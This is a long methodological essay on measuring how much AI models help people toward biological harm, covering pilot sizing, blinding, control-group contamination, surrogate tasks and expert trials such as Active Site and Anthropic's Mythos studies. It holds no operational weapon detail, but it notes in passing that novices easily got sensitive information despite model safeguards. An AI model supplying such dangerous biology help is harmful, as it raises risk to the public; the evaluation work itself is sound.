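Pilot studies can show whether a task is too hard or too easy, but only if they are large enough. Hong and colleagues consulted experts and ran pilot tests, yet their control group succeeded at cloning less than a third as often as they expected. If two of ten people in a pilot succeed, the 95% interval for the true success rate runs from about 6 to 51 percent, a range that includes both a serious floor effect and an ideal level of difficulty. If ten of 50 succeed, the interval narrows to about 11 to 33 percent, but a 50-person pilot would have been a third the size of the Active Site trial itself.

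It would also delay the answer. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in which employees with no laboratory experience attempted a simpler genetic engineering task, using either an AI model or only the internet. Even a pilot like this can take months to plan and run, and by then the developer may have released another model.

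Researchers can also adjust a task after the trial has started, as long as they don't know which group is doing better. When few participants succeeded at micropipetting on the first day, Hong and colleagues let people move on with a less accurate result. After the trial, but before they learned who was in which group, they lowered the standard for virus production fivefold because they could only give participants small amounts of DNA.

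A control group success rate between about 20 and 50 percent would leave room for a model to help and still give researchers enough successes to compare. But if almost no novice can do the real task, researchers have to make the trial less realistic by simplifying the task or allowing more time, and the uplift they measure on the easier version may not carry over.

### Training users and measuring how well they use the model

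The Active Site participants did use AI, sending an average of 23 prompts a day. But their training was a four-hour general introduction, and 40 percent never uploaded an image, although a photograph might help a model work out what went wrong in an experiment. According to the co-author writing for METR, such a trial measures a model's capability and its users' skill together.

Hong and colleagues found that people who used the models more did not do significantly better at cell culture, and they take this as evidence against a simple link between use and success. This evidence is weak because the interval around the estimated odds ratio of 1.39 is wide (0.71 to 2.73), and because people who were struggling may have asked more questions. A better test would randomly assign some people to longer training in using the model, with tasks similar but not identical to those in the trial.

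With more training, however, the trial measures what a well-prepared user gains, which overstates the gain for ordinary novices. For a release decision, an overestimate is usually the better error, since a determined attacker has time to practice. The training also has to come early enough for participants to benefit from it, and some of what they learn will be out of date when the next model appears.

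Researchers can measure how much help users failed to get by having a skilled prompter give the model the same questions directly. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) made a similar comparison with 57 novices on computer-based biology tasks. AI substantially improved the novices' results, but the models alone often did better still, so the novices were not getting the best available help. Most participants said they had little difficulty obtaining sensitive information despite the models' safeguards, so refusals are unlikely to explain the gap.

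In a laboratory trial, this check works only for steps that people can do on paper or a computer. Active Site could have asked each model to choose the DNA for the cloning task, first using participants' own questions and then an expert's. If the expert's questions had produced the right answer much more often, the trial would have understated what a skilled user could get from the models. If neither set of questions had produced it, the models would have been the obstacle. Someone would still have to read the transcripts, which METR's co-author expects to run to hundreds of pages for an eight-week trial.

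### Scoring the steps along the way

When few people finish a task, researchers can learn more by recording how far each person got. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into smaller steps and found that the AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps. Using a statistical model, they estimated the probability that AI helped people get further at between 81 and 96 percent, depending on the task.

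The AI group's lead on 21 of 22 steps is weaker evidence than it seems because the steps come in order, so a person who reaches a late step has passed the earlier ones and is counted several times. Before the trial, Hong and colleagues registered one intermediate milestone per task, which protects against choosing the most favorable steps afterward. The AI group did better on three of those four milestones and almost the same on virus production, but none of the differences was statistically significant.

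A milestone is also a surrogate for the outcome that matters. AI might help many more people complete the early steps without getting anyone to the end, and a developer that set its margin on those steps would then add safeguards it did not need. That is an acceptable risk if the alternative is an endpoint that hardly anyone reaches.

The milestones have to measure real progress, though. One step at which the AI group was ahead was requesting the correct materials for cloning, but the original count credited people who had requested the right DNA along with several wrong pieces. Scoring what people used takes longer, because someone has to go through the notebooks, but in this case it reduced the number who had passed the step from 56 to 33.

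## Blinding, expectations and control-group use of AI

In a drug trial, the placebo looks like the real pill, so neither patients nor doctors know who is taking which. Uplift trials can be only partly blinded, because participants can see whether they have a chatbot. That knowledge may change how hard they work, and graders who know which group a participant was in may mark differently. Control participants may also use AI in secret, which would make the model look safer than it is.

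| Who | Can researchers blind them? | Risk if they know the groups |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Almost never | They may work harder, or give up |
| Staff who run the sessions | Partly | They may encourage one group more |
| Graders | Yes, but some may guess | They may mark AI-assisted work up or down |
| Analysts | Yes | They may pick the test or exclusions that give the result they want |

### Blinding at Active Site

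The Active Site laboratory trial shows how much researchers can do to conceal group assignments. An independent statistician ran the random assignment and loaded the result directly into a database that hid it from the staff. Each participant submitted samples under a code they had to keep secret, such as WZQZ, and used a nickname, such as "Wise Wolf", day to day. Two coordinators who knew the groups carried the samples, but had no part in designing the study, assessing the outcomes or analyzing the data. The team tested samples from both groups in mixed batches, so that nobody could infer a participant's group from when a sample arrived.

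Hong and colleagues also finished their analysis plan and code before they learned who was in which group, so they could adjust the analysis to the data without favoring a result. They had registered a statistical test that is unreliable when few people succeed, and while still blinded they replaced it with Fisher's exact test, which is valid for small numbers.

The two groups worked in separate spaces. That stops people from passing tips between groups, but staff who see where someone works may be able to guess which group that person is in.

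Blinding the participants was not possible. All of them took the four-hour AI course before random assignment, which gave both groups the same starting knowledge but also made the control group aware of the AI help they were going without.

### What participants expect

An expectancy effect is a change in results caused by what people believe about a treatment. People who believe that AI will help them may persist for longer, or may trust a bad answer. In the control group, some people may get discouraged and give up, which makes uplift look larger. Others may try harder to prove they can manage without AI, which makes uplift look smaller. Underestimating uplift is more dangerous for a release decision because it can make a model look safer than it is.

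Active Site's data show little difference between the groups in effort or dropout. Average effort ratings were 5.7 in both groups in the first week, and 5.4 in the control group and 5.1 in the AI group in the last. These ratings were self-reported, so there could still have been a modest difference in effort. Twelve control participants and 13 people with AI dropped out or missed too many sessions. Between the second and eighth weeks, control participants became more convinced that AI would have helped them, while people who had it became less convinced that it did.

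### Experiments with a sham AI

Researchers in human-computer interaction have measured expectancy effects with sham AI systems. In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022), volunteers solved 20 word puzzles online. One group was told that the system would adapt the difficulty to their errors, and another that an AI would adapt it to their heart rate and emotions, read through the webcam. The control group was told that nothing would adapt. All three groups got the same puzzles. Among the 255 people in the analysis, those whose system supposedly adapted to errors expected to do better than the control group, and afterwards thought that they had. The webcam description had no significant effect on expectations.

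For *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (2026), von Felten, Müller and Schöning had 28 students click on targets with an ordinary mouse, a mouse supposedly guided by predictive AI, and one supposedly guided by AI and a body sensor. They staged a small setup error to make the story believable, and no participant suspected the deception. Expected performance rose from 3.6 to about 5.6 on a seven-point scale, but measured performance, which combines speed and accuracy, rose by about 1 percent or less. The differences in measured performance were not statistically significant, although a study of this size could easily miss a small effect.

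One experiment did find that people performed better when they believed an AI was active. Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023), in *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt*, asked 64 people to identify letters that flashed on a screen, with a sham AI supposedly active for half of the session. Participants averaged 604 milliseconds and 90.1 percent accuracy when they thought the AI was active, compared with 611 milliseconds and 89.4 percent when they did not. Telling people beforehand that the AI would make them worse did not remove the advantage.

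That is a small effect. Practice alone made people 23 milliseconds faster in the second half of the session. Only 27 of the 64 said they had fully believed in the AI, and the advantage was no smaller among the doubters, which is odd if belief caused it. (Kloft and colleagues asked about belief after revealing the trick, so some people may have exaggerated their doubts.)

All these tasks took about an hour or less, and none required much judgment or persistence. Expectations may matter more in an eight-week trial, where people have many chances to give up. Expectations may also affect people's decisions. *Blind trust in enhancement technologies encourages risk-taking*, from the Finnish research institute HIIT, describes a card game in which 27 people believed that a sham brain-computer interface was helping them. Most thought it had worked, and they took greater risks.

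### Could an uplift trial have a sham group?

A sham chatbot is harder to disguise than a sham mouse, because the mouse's supposed help is invisible and a chatbot's help is the text on the screen. A novice who gets nonsense from a chatbot will notice within minutes. A sham that gave plausible but useless answers would be worse, because it would waste the control group's time and lower its success rate. The trial would then overstate uplift compared with having no AI.

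Hiding which model people have is much more practical. Both groups could use the same chat window, with the new model behind it for one group and an older model for the other. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) suggests this could work. People in the study used real language models of different quality under different descriptions, and their evaluations reflected what they expected more than how well they did. Users who judge a model by its description may find it hard to tell which one they have.

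The same study found that model quality predicted people's performance (p = 0.0006), while the description did not (p = 0.28). This does not rule out a sizable expectancy effect. The estimated effect of the description was 0.14, with a 95% interval from about −0.11 to 0.39, and the upper end is close to the 0.44 estimated for model quality.

Hiding which model participants are using blinds only the comparison between new and old models, because people in a group with no chatbot would still know they didn't have one. But the design would help to settle a dispute about marginal risk, and researchers could check the blinding by asking participants at the end which model they thought they had.

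### Bias, or part of what AI does

Robin Welsch, one of the researchers behind the letter experiment, concludes in Aalto University's *Just believing that an AI is helping boosts your performance* that many studies "may have been skewed in favor of AI systems" by people's expectations. Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab instead argues in Axios' *Placebo effect shapes how we see AI* (2023) that outcomes depend on both the AI and how people respond to it.

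In an experiment that supports Maes, researchers told some people that a mental health chatbot was caring, others that it was manipulative, and others that it had no motive. According to Scientific American, people who expected a caring bot were more positive toward it, and the bot, which ran on the language model GPT-3, became more positive in return. The effect did not appear with ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot. Expectations can therefore change what users type to a language model and the help they get from it, so researchers can't simply subtract the expectancy effect from the results.

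Paskov and colleagues treat this as a choice about what a study is meant to measure. Maes's view is better for a release decision, because a real attacker will also know that they have an AI, and if confidence in it keeps them working for another month, that is part of the danger. Welsch's objection is right when the aim is to make a claim about the model's technical ability or to compare trials that described their models differently.

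Control participants may feel disappointed at not getting AI, or try to outdo the group that did. These reactions are a source of error, because someone planning an attack without AI would not have just been denied it by random assignment. Researchers could reduce this error by not telling control participants about the AI group until the trial ends. They would need an ethics board's approval, and they would have to hold the AI course after random assignment, for the AI group only.

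### Graders who can guess

Most of Active Site's outcomes came from instruments, such as a cell counter, so the graders' opinions mattered little. Trials that grade written plans, like those at Amazon, RAND and OpenAI, are more vulnerable to grader bias. Even with names and group labels removed, a grader who uses chatbots every day may recognize a chatbot's typical phrasing and layout.

There seems to be little direct evidence on how often graders correctly guess which plans were made with AI help. If they guess right for 70 percent of plans in each group and add half a point whenever they think AI helped, they will add it to 70 percent of the AI group's plans and 30 percent of the control group's, creating a false uplift of 0.2 points. If they distrust AI and take off half a point instead, they will hide 0.2 points of real uplift. On OpenAI's 10-point scale, where GPT-4 raised experts' accuracy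 by 0.88 points, a bias of this size would be noticeable but would not reverse the result.

Trials should ask graders to guess which group produced each plan. These guesses must be interpreted carefully. A grader may guess "AI" simply because the plan is good, in which case correct guesses reflect real uplift rather than a failure of blinding.

Rewriting every plan in one style would hide the clues, but it has considerable drawbacks. Amazon's participants produced about 700 plans, counting revisions. At an hour each, rewriting them would take an editor who understands the subject about four months of full-time work, and it would expose one more person to dangerous material. The editor may also clarify a muddled plan or blur a precise one. A language model could do the rewriting more cheaply, but it might correct the control group's mistakes, which would give that group AI help.

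A sensible compromise is to rewrite a random sample of perhaps 100 plans and have different graders mark the original and rewritten versions. If the gap between the groups is about the same in both, style probably matters little. Researchers could also have everyone fill in the same form from the start, although a detailed form would show novices what a plan needs to contain.

### How control groups get AI

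Contamination occurs when control participants use AI despite being assigned to work without it. One researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues expected more cheating than in drug trials, where patients usually can't get the drug elsewhere. Control participants can open a chatbot on their own phones or read the AI summaries in search results. Someone in the AI group can also pass a model's suggestions on to them.

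Active Site gave participants laptops and phones and blocked all known AI tools, including search summaries, on the devices and on the network. It also blocked email and messaging, and let participants read forums but not post questions. Software recorded what they did on the devices. Participants also had to promise not to study the tasks at home, which the filters could not enforce.

At the end of the study, Hong and colleagues asked the 76 control participants whether they had used AI during it. Sixty-five said never, two said once, two said occasionally, and seven gave no answer. Excluding the four who admitted using AI did not change the conclusions. The true number may be higher, because people seldom like to admit breaking rules and participants received a bonus for completing the protocol. Some of the researchers interviewed by Paskov and colleagues recommend an amnesty period after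 the trial, when participants can admit AI use without penalty.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* also recommends assigning whole groups, such as classes, to the same condition when people are likely to share what they learn. This prevents some indirect help but usually requires more participants, since members of a class tend to resemble each other.

### How contamination hides uplift

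Suppose a fraction c of the control group uses AI and gets its full benefit. These people succeed at the AI group's rate, p(AI), and the rest at the true control rate, p(control). The control group's observed success rate is then (1 − c) × p(control) + c × p(AI). Subtracting this from p(AI) gives

observed difference = true difference × (1 − c)

If the secret users have a weaker model that gives only half the benefit, c counts for half as much.

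With 2,000 people per group and no AI use in the control group, the model that raises success from 20 to 35 percent clearly fails a test against the 10-point margin, because the expected 90% interval for the uplift runs from about 12.7 to 17.3 points. If half of the control group secretly uses AI, that group's success rate rises to 27.5 percent and the measured difference shrinks to 7.5 points. The expected interval then runs from about 5.1 to 9.9 points, and the model passes.

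Recruiting more people would make the estimate more precise but would not remove the bias. In a small trial, the more likely error is to miss the uplift altogether. With 100 people per group, the same contamination cuts the chance of a statistically significant result from about two in three to one in five.

Control participants' use of AI shrinks ratios even more than differences. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as the control group. If one control participant in ten had secretly used AI and gained its full benefit, the measured ratio would have fallen by about a quarter, from 4.16 to about 3.2, and the difference in accuracy by only a tenth.

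Researchers who know c, the share of the control group that used AI, can correct for the dilution by dividing the difference and its interval by 1 − c. In the example, c is 0.5, so the interval of 5.1 to 9.9 points becomes about 10.2 to 19.8, and the model fails, as it should. But if only 20 percent of the control group admits to using AI, the corrected interval is about 6 to 12 points and the trial looks inconclusive.

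The same calculation is fairly reassuring about Active Site. If the four control participants who admitted using AI and the seven who gave no answer all got its full benefit, the upper limit for uplift on the core tasks would rise from 6.9 to about 8.1 points. It would reach 10 only if about 24 of the 76 control participants had used AI and got its full benefit.

### Analysis by assigned group and by protocol followed

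The full analysis set keeps everyone in their assigned group, as the treatment policy strategy requires. The per-protocol set includes only people who followed the rules. Rule-breaking tends to shrink the measured difference between groups, so the full set is usually the cautious choice in a superiority trial but favors the sponsor in a trial that aims to show no difference. Non-inferiority trials therefore usually report both sets, and a developer should have to pass in both.

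Active Site's per-protocol set contained 128 of the 153 participants. An independent committee decided who qualified without knowing which group each participant was in. In this set, the upper limit for uplift on the core tasks was 8.2 points instead of 6.9, still below the 10-point margin. But inclusion depended on attendance and participation, so control participants who had used AI could stay in the set, and Hong and colleagues had to check separately how these participants affected the result.

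Even excluding control participants who used AI can mislead. Suppose AI adds 15 percentage points to everyone's chance of success, and 20 of 100 control participants use it secretly because they are badly stuck. Without AI, one of those 20 would have succeeded, along with 19 of the other 80. With AI, four of the 20 succeed, so the control group's success rate is 23 percent. The AI group's rate is 35 percent, so an analysis of all participants shows an uplift of 12 points. A per-protocol analysis drops the 20, which leaves a control success rate of 19 out of 80, or about 24 percent, and an uplift of 11 points. The two estimates are close to each other, but both are below the true uplift of 15 points.

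## Participants and tasks that stand in for attackers and attacks

Even in a trial with perfect blinding and no contamination, researchers have to make two substitutions. They can't recruit people who want to commit mass murder, so they recruit volunteers. They also can't let volunteers build a weapon, so they set a harmless task or ask for a written plan. Either substitution can make the measured uplift too high or too low.

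### How volunteers differ from attackers

| | Usual trial | Real attacker | Measured uplift is probably |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | Beginners, or graduates in a nearby field | Anyone from a beginner to a specialist | Too low if the model helps skilled users more, too high if they need it less |
| Motivation and pay | Volunteers, often on an hourly wage | Determined to finish | Too low |
| Time | Hours to weeks | Months or years | Too low in very short trials, too high in some longer ones |
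| Teamwork | Mostly people working alone | One person or a group | Too high for groups that already have the missing skills |
| Experience with AI | A few hours of training | As much practice as they want | Too low |
| Working conditions | Supplied materials, staff nearby | Secrecy, improvised equipment | Too high if the model can't help with these obstacles |

In the study behind *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, most people who took the written tests earned an hourly wage with no bonus for good results. The researchers see this as a protection against cheating, but it also gave participants little reason to spend another hour on a hard question. A bonus for finishing would bring their determination closer to an attacker's. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* warns that pay can attract people who are there for the money and approach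 the task differently, and that ethical rules limit how much researchers can offer. It expects most studies to recruit college students, who tend to be motivated and to know AI already, so the bias from low motivation and unfamiliarity with AI may be smaller than it looks.

The length of a trial affects how much uplift it measures. Suppose people without AI need 200 days on average to finish a task, people with AI need 100, and everyone in a group has the same chance of finishing on any given day. After a week, 3 percent of the control group and 7 percent of the AI group have finished. After eight weeks the figures are 24 and 43 percent, a gap of 19 points. After two years nearly everyone in both groups has finished, and the gap is under 3 points. A model that only saves time therefore shows little uplift in a very short trial and a lot in a medium one, but gives a patient attacker very little.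 The time saved may still matter, since a slow attacker is easier to catch.

Whether participants should work together depends on the threat being studied. The Los Alamos researchers kept theirs apart because they were modeling a lone attacker, and they note that a study of groups would need a different design. A group may benefit less from the model if it includes a biologist who already knows what the model would tell a beginner. But a group can also assign one member to get the most out of the model, which a person working alone at a laboratory bench may not have time to do.

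### Averages and rare successes

Most trials compare averages, but an attack needs only one person to succeed. Vaccaro and colleagues give this as one reason findings from ordinary research on people and AI don't carry over to misuse, where the worst case matters more than the typical one.

Suppose that experts grade plans from 0 to 100 and that only plans scoring 80 or more would work. Suppose also that scores without AI follow a bell curve with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, so about 1 plan in 740 would work. A model that adds 5 points to every plan more than quadruples that share, to about 1 in 160. A model that adds 10 points to the worse half of the plans and nothing to the better half also raises the average by 5 points, but produces no more working plans. A trial with 100 people per group would very probably detect the higher average with either model. Nearly half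 of such trials of the first model, the more dangerous one, would contain no working plan in either group.

Researchers should therefore also report the best results in each group, but they need groups of equal size to compare those results. If 12 people have a model and 6 do not, and the model makes no difference, the best plan will still come from the larger group two times out of three.

When nobody succeeds, the rule of three gives a limit on how common success could be. If the true success rate is p, the chance that none of n people succeed is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5 percent and solving for p gives approximately

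p ≈ 3 / n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. No successes among 100 people therefore leaves an upper 95% limit of about 3 percent. Ruling out a success rate of 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 people. (For very small groups the rule is a little too high. With ten people it gives 30 percent, and the exact limit is 26 percent.) The same number is a limit on uplift, since a model can't add more successes than its users have. It applies only to people like the participants, with the same task and the same amount of time.

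The Los Alamos researchers suggest a different rule of thumb for group size: divide 1 by the probability that the attacker would give up after a failed attempt. If a dedicated attacker has a 1 percent chance of giving up after each failure, the group with the model should have at least 100 people. If every attempt failed, such an attacker would make 100 attempts on average before giving up, so 100 participants who try once each make about as many attempts as one attacker.

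This rule accounts for repeated attempts, which few trials do. With a 1 percent chance of success per attempt, that attacker would have about a 50 percent chance of eventually succeeding. But 100 participants are too few to show that such an attacker would fail. If each has a 1 percent chance of success, there is a 37 percent chance that nobody succeeds, and it takes about 300 participants to reduce that to 5 percent. Repeated attempts by one person also differ from attempts by 100 separate beginners because the one person learns from each failure.

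### The Los Alamos pilot

The rule comes from the Los Alamos pilot, which had ten participants, all new to laboratory work. The researchers randomly assigned five to use the internet alone and five to use the internet and OpenAI's o1 model. Over about three days, each person had to get harmless bacteria to take up a supplied piece of DNA and make a protein from it. Anyone who failed could try once more.

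| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Finished every step at the first attempt | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Finished within two attempts | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Instrument confirmed the protein | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

The AI group did better on each measure, but the 95% interval for the difference in confirmed results runs from about −32 to +60 percentage points. Staff helped participants who got stuck, which probably raised success in both groups. The researchers say the results are consistent with uplift, but the study was too small to establish it.

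They also argue that uplift studies shouldn't aim for statistical significance, because people vary too much and the outcome is too hard to measure. They would rather record exactly where people go wrong. While preparing the pilot, for instance, they tried a version of ChatGPT with vision and voice, and it often told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none. Such observations help explain how a model fails its users and can suggest safeguards, such as having the model refuse to give detailed instructions for laboratory equipment. But they don't show whether uplift is above or below a threshold. The researchers believe that regulators and developers don't currently need a single yes-or-no answer, although the decision to release a model is itself yes-or-no.

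They also recommend tasks that almost nobody in the control group can finish, and they judged their own too easy. Such tasks risk floor effects, but they can work if the model makes a large difference. With 100 people per group and no successes in the control group, six successes in the AI group are enough for statistical significance. If the model raises success from zero to only 2 percent, however, the trial will almost certainly fail to detect the difference.

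### Why a surrogate can mislead

Harmless tasks are surrogate endpoints, which doctors have learned to distrust even when they predict the real outcome well. In the 1980s, doctors knew that heart attack survivors with many irregular heartbeats were more likely to die. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppressed those heartbeats, so doctors prescribed them to prevent deaths. When the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial compared the drugs with a placebo, more than twice as many patients died on the drugs.

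The irregular heartbeats were partly a sign of heart damage. The drugs removed this sign without repairing the damage, and they could also cause fatal rhythms. A surrogate is a reliable guide to a treatment's effect on the outcome only if the treatment affects the outcome entirely through the surrogate. Doctors can check this by comparing several trials that measured both the surrogate and the outcome.

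A biology test can mislead in the same way. Among people without AI, those with high scores are usually better in the laboratory, because years of training improve both. Suppose trained scientists score 60 percent on a test and complete a laboratory task half the time, while novices score 10 percent and complete it one time in 20. If a chatbot raises the novices' score to 60 percent, we shouldn't expect half of them to complete the task, because they have the answers without the training. A test can also understate how much a model helps. A model that can identify what went wrong in an experiment from photographs might help people a great deal in the laboratory but hardly change their scores on a written test.

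Each kind of task leaves out something that attackers must do. Test questions are cheap and easy to grade, but someone else has already worked out what to ask. People who write a plan have to find the right questions themselves, but nobody learns whether the plan would work. Laboratory work tests whether people can carry out a procedure, but researchers usually supply the materials, which an attacker would have to obtain in secret.

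Suppose an attack requires a good plan and then successful laboratory work, and novices manage each 10 percent of the time, so 1 percent manage both. If a model triples their success at planning but doesn't help with the laboratory work, 3 percent manage both. Success at the whole attack also triples, but it rises by only 2 percentage points, compared with 20 for planning. If the model also raises laboratory success from 10 to 15 percent, the whole attack succeeds 4.5 times as often as without the model. If laboratory success instead falls to 5 percent because people trust the model's bad advice, the whole attack succeeds 1.5 times as often. A trial that grades only plans can't distinguish between these cases.

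### Test scores against laboratory results

The largest uplift in a public study was measured on test questions and computer tasks. Researchers at the data company Scale AI and at SecureBio studied 57 novices on eight sets of biology problems. Ten people without a science background answered six sets of written questions over two months, alternating between having AI and having only the internet. The other 47, who could program, mostly did one longer computing task each, with or without AI. Novices with AI could use several leading models from 2025 and outperformed the control condition on seven of the eight sets.

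Novices' accuracy was about 5 percent without AI and just over 17 percent with it, or about 3.5 times as high. The researchers describe novices with AI as 4.16 times as accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that number is an odds ratio. The effect is still large, though six of the eight sets depend on the same ten people.

Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four question sets that experts had taken. On questions about troubleshooting virology experiments, novices scored 5 percent with the internet and 28 percent with AI, and experts scored 22 percent. On molecular biology, experts scored 33 percent and novices with AI scored 25 percent. The comparison favors the novices because they had up to an hour and a half for each question on these sets, while experts had 15 to 30 minutes. In molecular biology, the AI alone scored 49 percent, nearly twice as much as the novices using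 it.

The one exception to the uplift was a long virology design task, on which the control group scored 58 percent and the AI group 53. The researchers had given everyone the published paper containing the key information, and they suspect this made the task a test of reading rather than searching. If so, AI helped on the other tasks partly by finding the right source, and a novice who gets that source from somebody else would gain less from the model. The instructions for this task also accidentally omitted a required section, so the result is weak evidence either way.

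The Active Site trial used models from the same period, and its results can be put on the same scale. Its odds ratios for individual laboratory tasks range from about 0.8 for cloning to 1.8 for cell culture, far below 4.16. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) infers from the two studies that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical laboratory work.

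That is probably true of those models, but poor manual skill is only part of the reason, since wrong advice also contributed to Active Site's cloning failures. A test question contains all the facts the model needs, whereas a confused novice may leave out the important one. Tests also give full credit for a right answer even if the person didn't know it was right. In the Scale AI and SecureBio study, novices with AI were right only about 45 percent of the time when they said they were completely certain, and a confident mistake in a laboratory can delay the work by weeks.

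Vaccaro and colleagues propose a way to check whether a harmless task can stand in for a dangerous one. Researchers would describe many tasks along the same set of dimensions and calculate how similar they are. They would extend findings from the harmless task to the dangerous one only if results on the harmless task predicted results on similar tasks well enough, for example by explaining more than a quarter of the variation in new data.

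This is better than choosing tasks by intuition, but it has the same weakness as the heartbeat drugs. Performance on a task can explain a quarter of the variation between people, or much more, and researchers can still draw the wrong conclusion from it about what a model adds. They would have to test whether *uplift* on one task predicts uplift on another, which requires a trial for every pair of tasks. Nobody can run that trial for the most dangerous tasks, so uplift on those will always have to be extrapolated.

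Developers have found this problem in their own tests. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that it would retire an automated DNA-design test because it increasingly doubted that the scores meaningfully indicated whether the designs would work in a living cell. The grading could reject valid approaches and pass designs with no biological function.

### Developers' trials with experts

Thresholds for novel weapons concern skilled teams, so novices are the wrong participants for testing them. In April 2026, Anthropic reported a trial with biologists in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview (a developer's description of a new model and its tests). The participants had doctorates or similar training but no background in weapons or defense. They had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for a demanding virology procedure. Six used only the internet, ten also had the older Claude Opus 4.6,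 and twelve had Mythos Preview with its safeguards removed. The model also did the task alone five times, bringing the total to 33 entries, 28 of them from people.

Anthropic found that protocols written with Mythos Preview were significantly better than those of the internet-only group, reportedly earning an average of 64% of the available marks, compared with 37%. But the grading scheme also listed 18 critical failures, any one of which would ruin the procedure. Protocols written with Mythos Preview had 4.3 of these on average, compared with 6.6 for Opus 4.6, and the best had two. No group produced a protocol that would have worked.

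The model helped experts a great deal as measured by marks, but the uplift was zero as measured by working protocols. With no successes among 12 people, however, the success rate could still be as high as 22 percent by the exact version of the rule of three. A protocol with four fatal mistakes fails just as one with seven does, but someone who can find and correct the mistakes has fewer to fix. The marks are therefore more informative about teams with real expertise than about people who would follow the protocol as written.

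Anthropic's more recent trials are even smaller. In June 2026, it tested Claude Mythos 5 by comparing seven chemists who had the model with three who had only the internet. It also asked five teams, each with a biologist, an operations expert and a skilled AI user, to plan a biological catastrophe. All five plans had critical gaps, which puts the upper confidence limit on the rate of plans without such gaps at 45 percent.

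Another exercise for Mythos 5 avoided asking anyone to plan an attack by using a beneficial task, protecting a crop from an engineered disease. Six biologists, three of them specialists in plant disease, each worked with an AI expert. Two of the three non-specialist teams beat all the specialist teams, which Anthropic took as a sign that the model had canceled out the difference in knowledge. If the six teams were equally good, luck alone would produce a result at least that favorable to the non-specialists one time in five, so the exercise can't show that the non-specialists were better. It also can't rule out a moderate advantage for specialists. When Anthropic repeated the exercise in September with Mythos 5.1 and five teams, the specialists came out slightly ahead, though the graders could not reliably tell whose work was whose.

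The graders of the June exercise estimated that the teams' work, which took 16 hours with AI, would have taken 40 to 95 working days without it. There was no control group doing the task without the model, so the estimate is only the graders' opinion.

*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* ("CB" means chemical and biological) agrees with Anthropic that the model is probably below the threshold for novel weapons. It objects that the judgment rests on subjective ratings from possibly fewer than ten experts, and that Anthropic disclosed no independent check. Only three experts rated the model on chemistry. Two rated it equal to a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it zero. The three disagreed so much that replacing one of them could change the result.

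Experts are scarce and differ greatly, so a better design would compare each expert with themselves. Everyone does two tasks of similar difficulty, one with the model and one without, and half of them start with the model. If scores on the two tasks correlate at 0.7, this design needs about a seventh as many people as one with separate groups. Detecting a gain of half a standard deviation with 95 percent power would then take a little over 30 experts instead of about 210. However, people who use the model for the first task may carry what they learned from it into the second.

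### Expert uplift or novice uplift

Some biosecurity researchers think that trials with novices measure the wrong thing. Skilled people know what to ask and can spot a bad answer, so they should benefit from a better model before novices do. If regulators wait until novices succeed in a trial, experts may already have had dangerous help for a long time. Past attackers were often not novices. Members of Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, had graduate degrees in science, and US investigators attributed the anthrax letters of 2001 to a biodefense researcher. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, discusses five cases in which scientists used Claude for biology research that worried Anthropic, though the conversations don't establish that anyone meant harm.

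The counterargument is that novices far outnumber experts. Suppose one person in a million would attempt a biological attack, in a country with 300 million people and 200,000 holders of biology doctorates. That gives 300 potential attackers, 0.2 of them with a doctorate, or about 1,500 novices for every expert. If a model raises experts' chance of success by 5 percentage points, it will add more successful attacks by novices than by experts if it raises novices' chance by more than 1 in 30,000.

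No trial could exclude a gain that small, because by the rule of three, researchers would need about 90,000 novices to use the model with none of them succeeding. This calculation assumes that experts are no more likely than others to attempt an attack and that their attacks kill no more people. If an expert's attack killed 100 times as many, the break-even point would be 1 in 300, and 900 novices without a success would be enough. That is still nearly six times as many people as Active Site recruited for both of its groups combined.

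The two arguments can both be right, because one concerns which group becomes dangerous first and the other concerns which adds more risk in the end. For an early warning, the important question is whether experts gain more. In OpenAI's tests, experts gained more from GPT-4 than students did, but the experts had a version that did not refuse dangerous questions. Anthropic found that chemists with more expertise gained more from Mythos 5, and that users of Mythos 5.1 caught more of its errors when they knew how to challenge it. But several experts who tested Mythos Preview thought it helped most where the user knew least. One of them cautioned that people may fail to notice a model's errors outside their own field.

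People whose expertise falls between that of novices and specialists may matter most. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that experts could use AI to work in neighboring fields. Such people outnumber specialists and need less help than novices. A trial could recruit all three groups and estimate the uplift for each separately.

Testing experts gives an early warning only while the user's skill still affects the result. In the Mythos Preview trial, the model working alone averaged 4.0 critical failures, about the same as the biologists using it. If a model can do the work without a skilled user, novices can get the same help as experts on the day it is released.

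## Comparing the AI alone with human experts

When models were weaker, developers could compare an AI working alone with a human baseline and draw the reassuring conclusion that a model scoring below experts couldn't give expert help.

A model that scores below experts can still help users, because most of them don't have an expert to ask. On the virology troubleshooting questions where novices scored 5 percent and experts 22 percent, a novice who copied the answers of a model that scored 15 percent would triple their score. The model could also help experts if it correctly answered questions they got wrong. For example, if an expert could answer 40 percent of the questions, a model could answer 30 percent, and their successes were independent, an expert who recognized the model's correct answers would score 58 percent.

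A low average also doesn't show what a model can achieve with repeated attempts. If a model completes a task on 20 percent of attempts and experts on 50 percent, ten independent attempts by the model have an 89 percent chance of including at least one success, which is enough for a user who can tell which attempt worked. The measured score itself may be too low. McCaslin and colleagues point out that readers often can't tell whether a model did badly because it lacked the ability, because the evaluators didn't elicit its full ability, or because its safeguards interfered.

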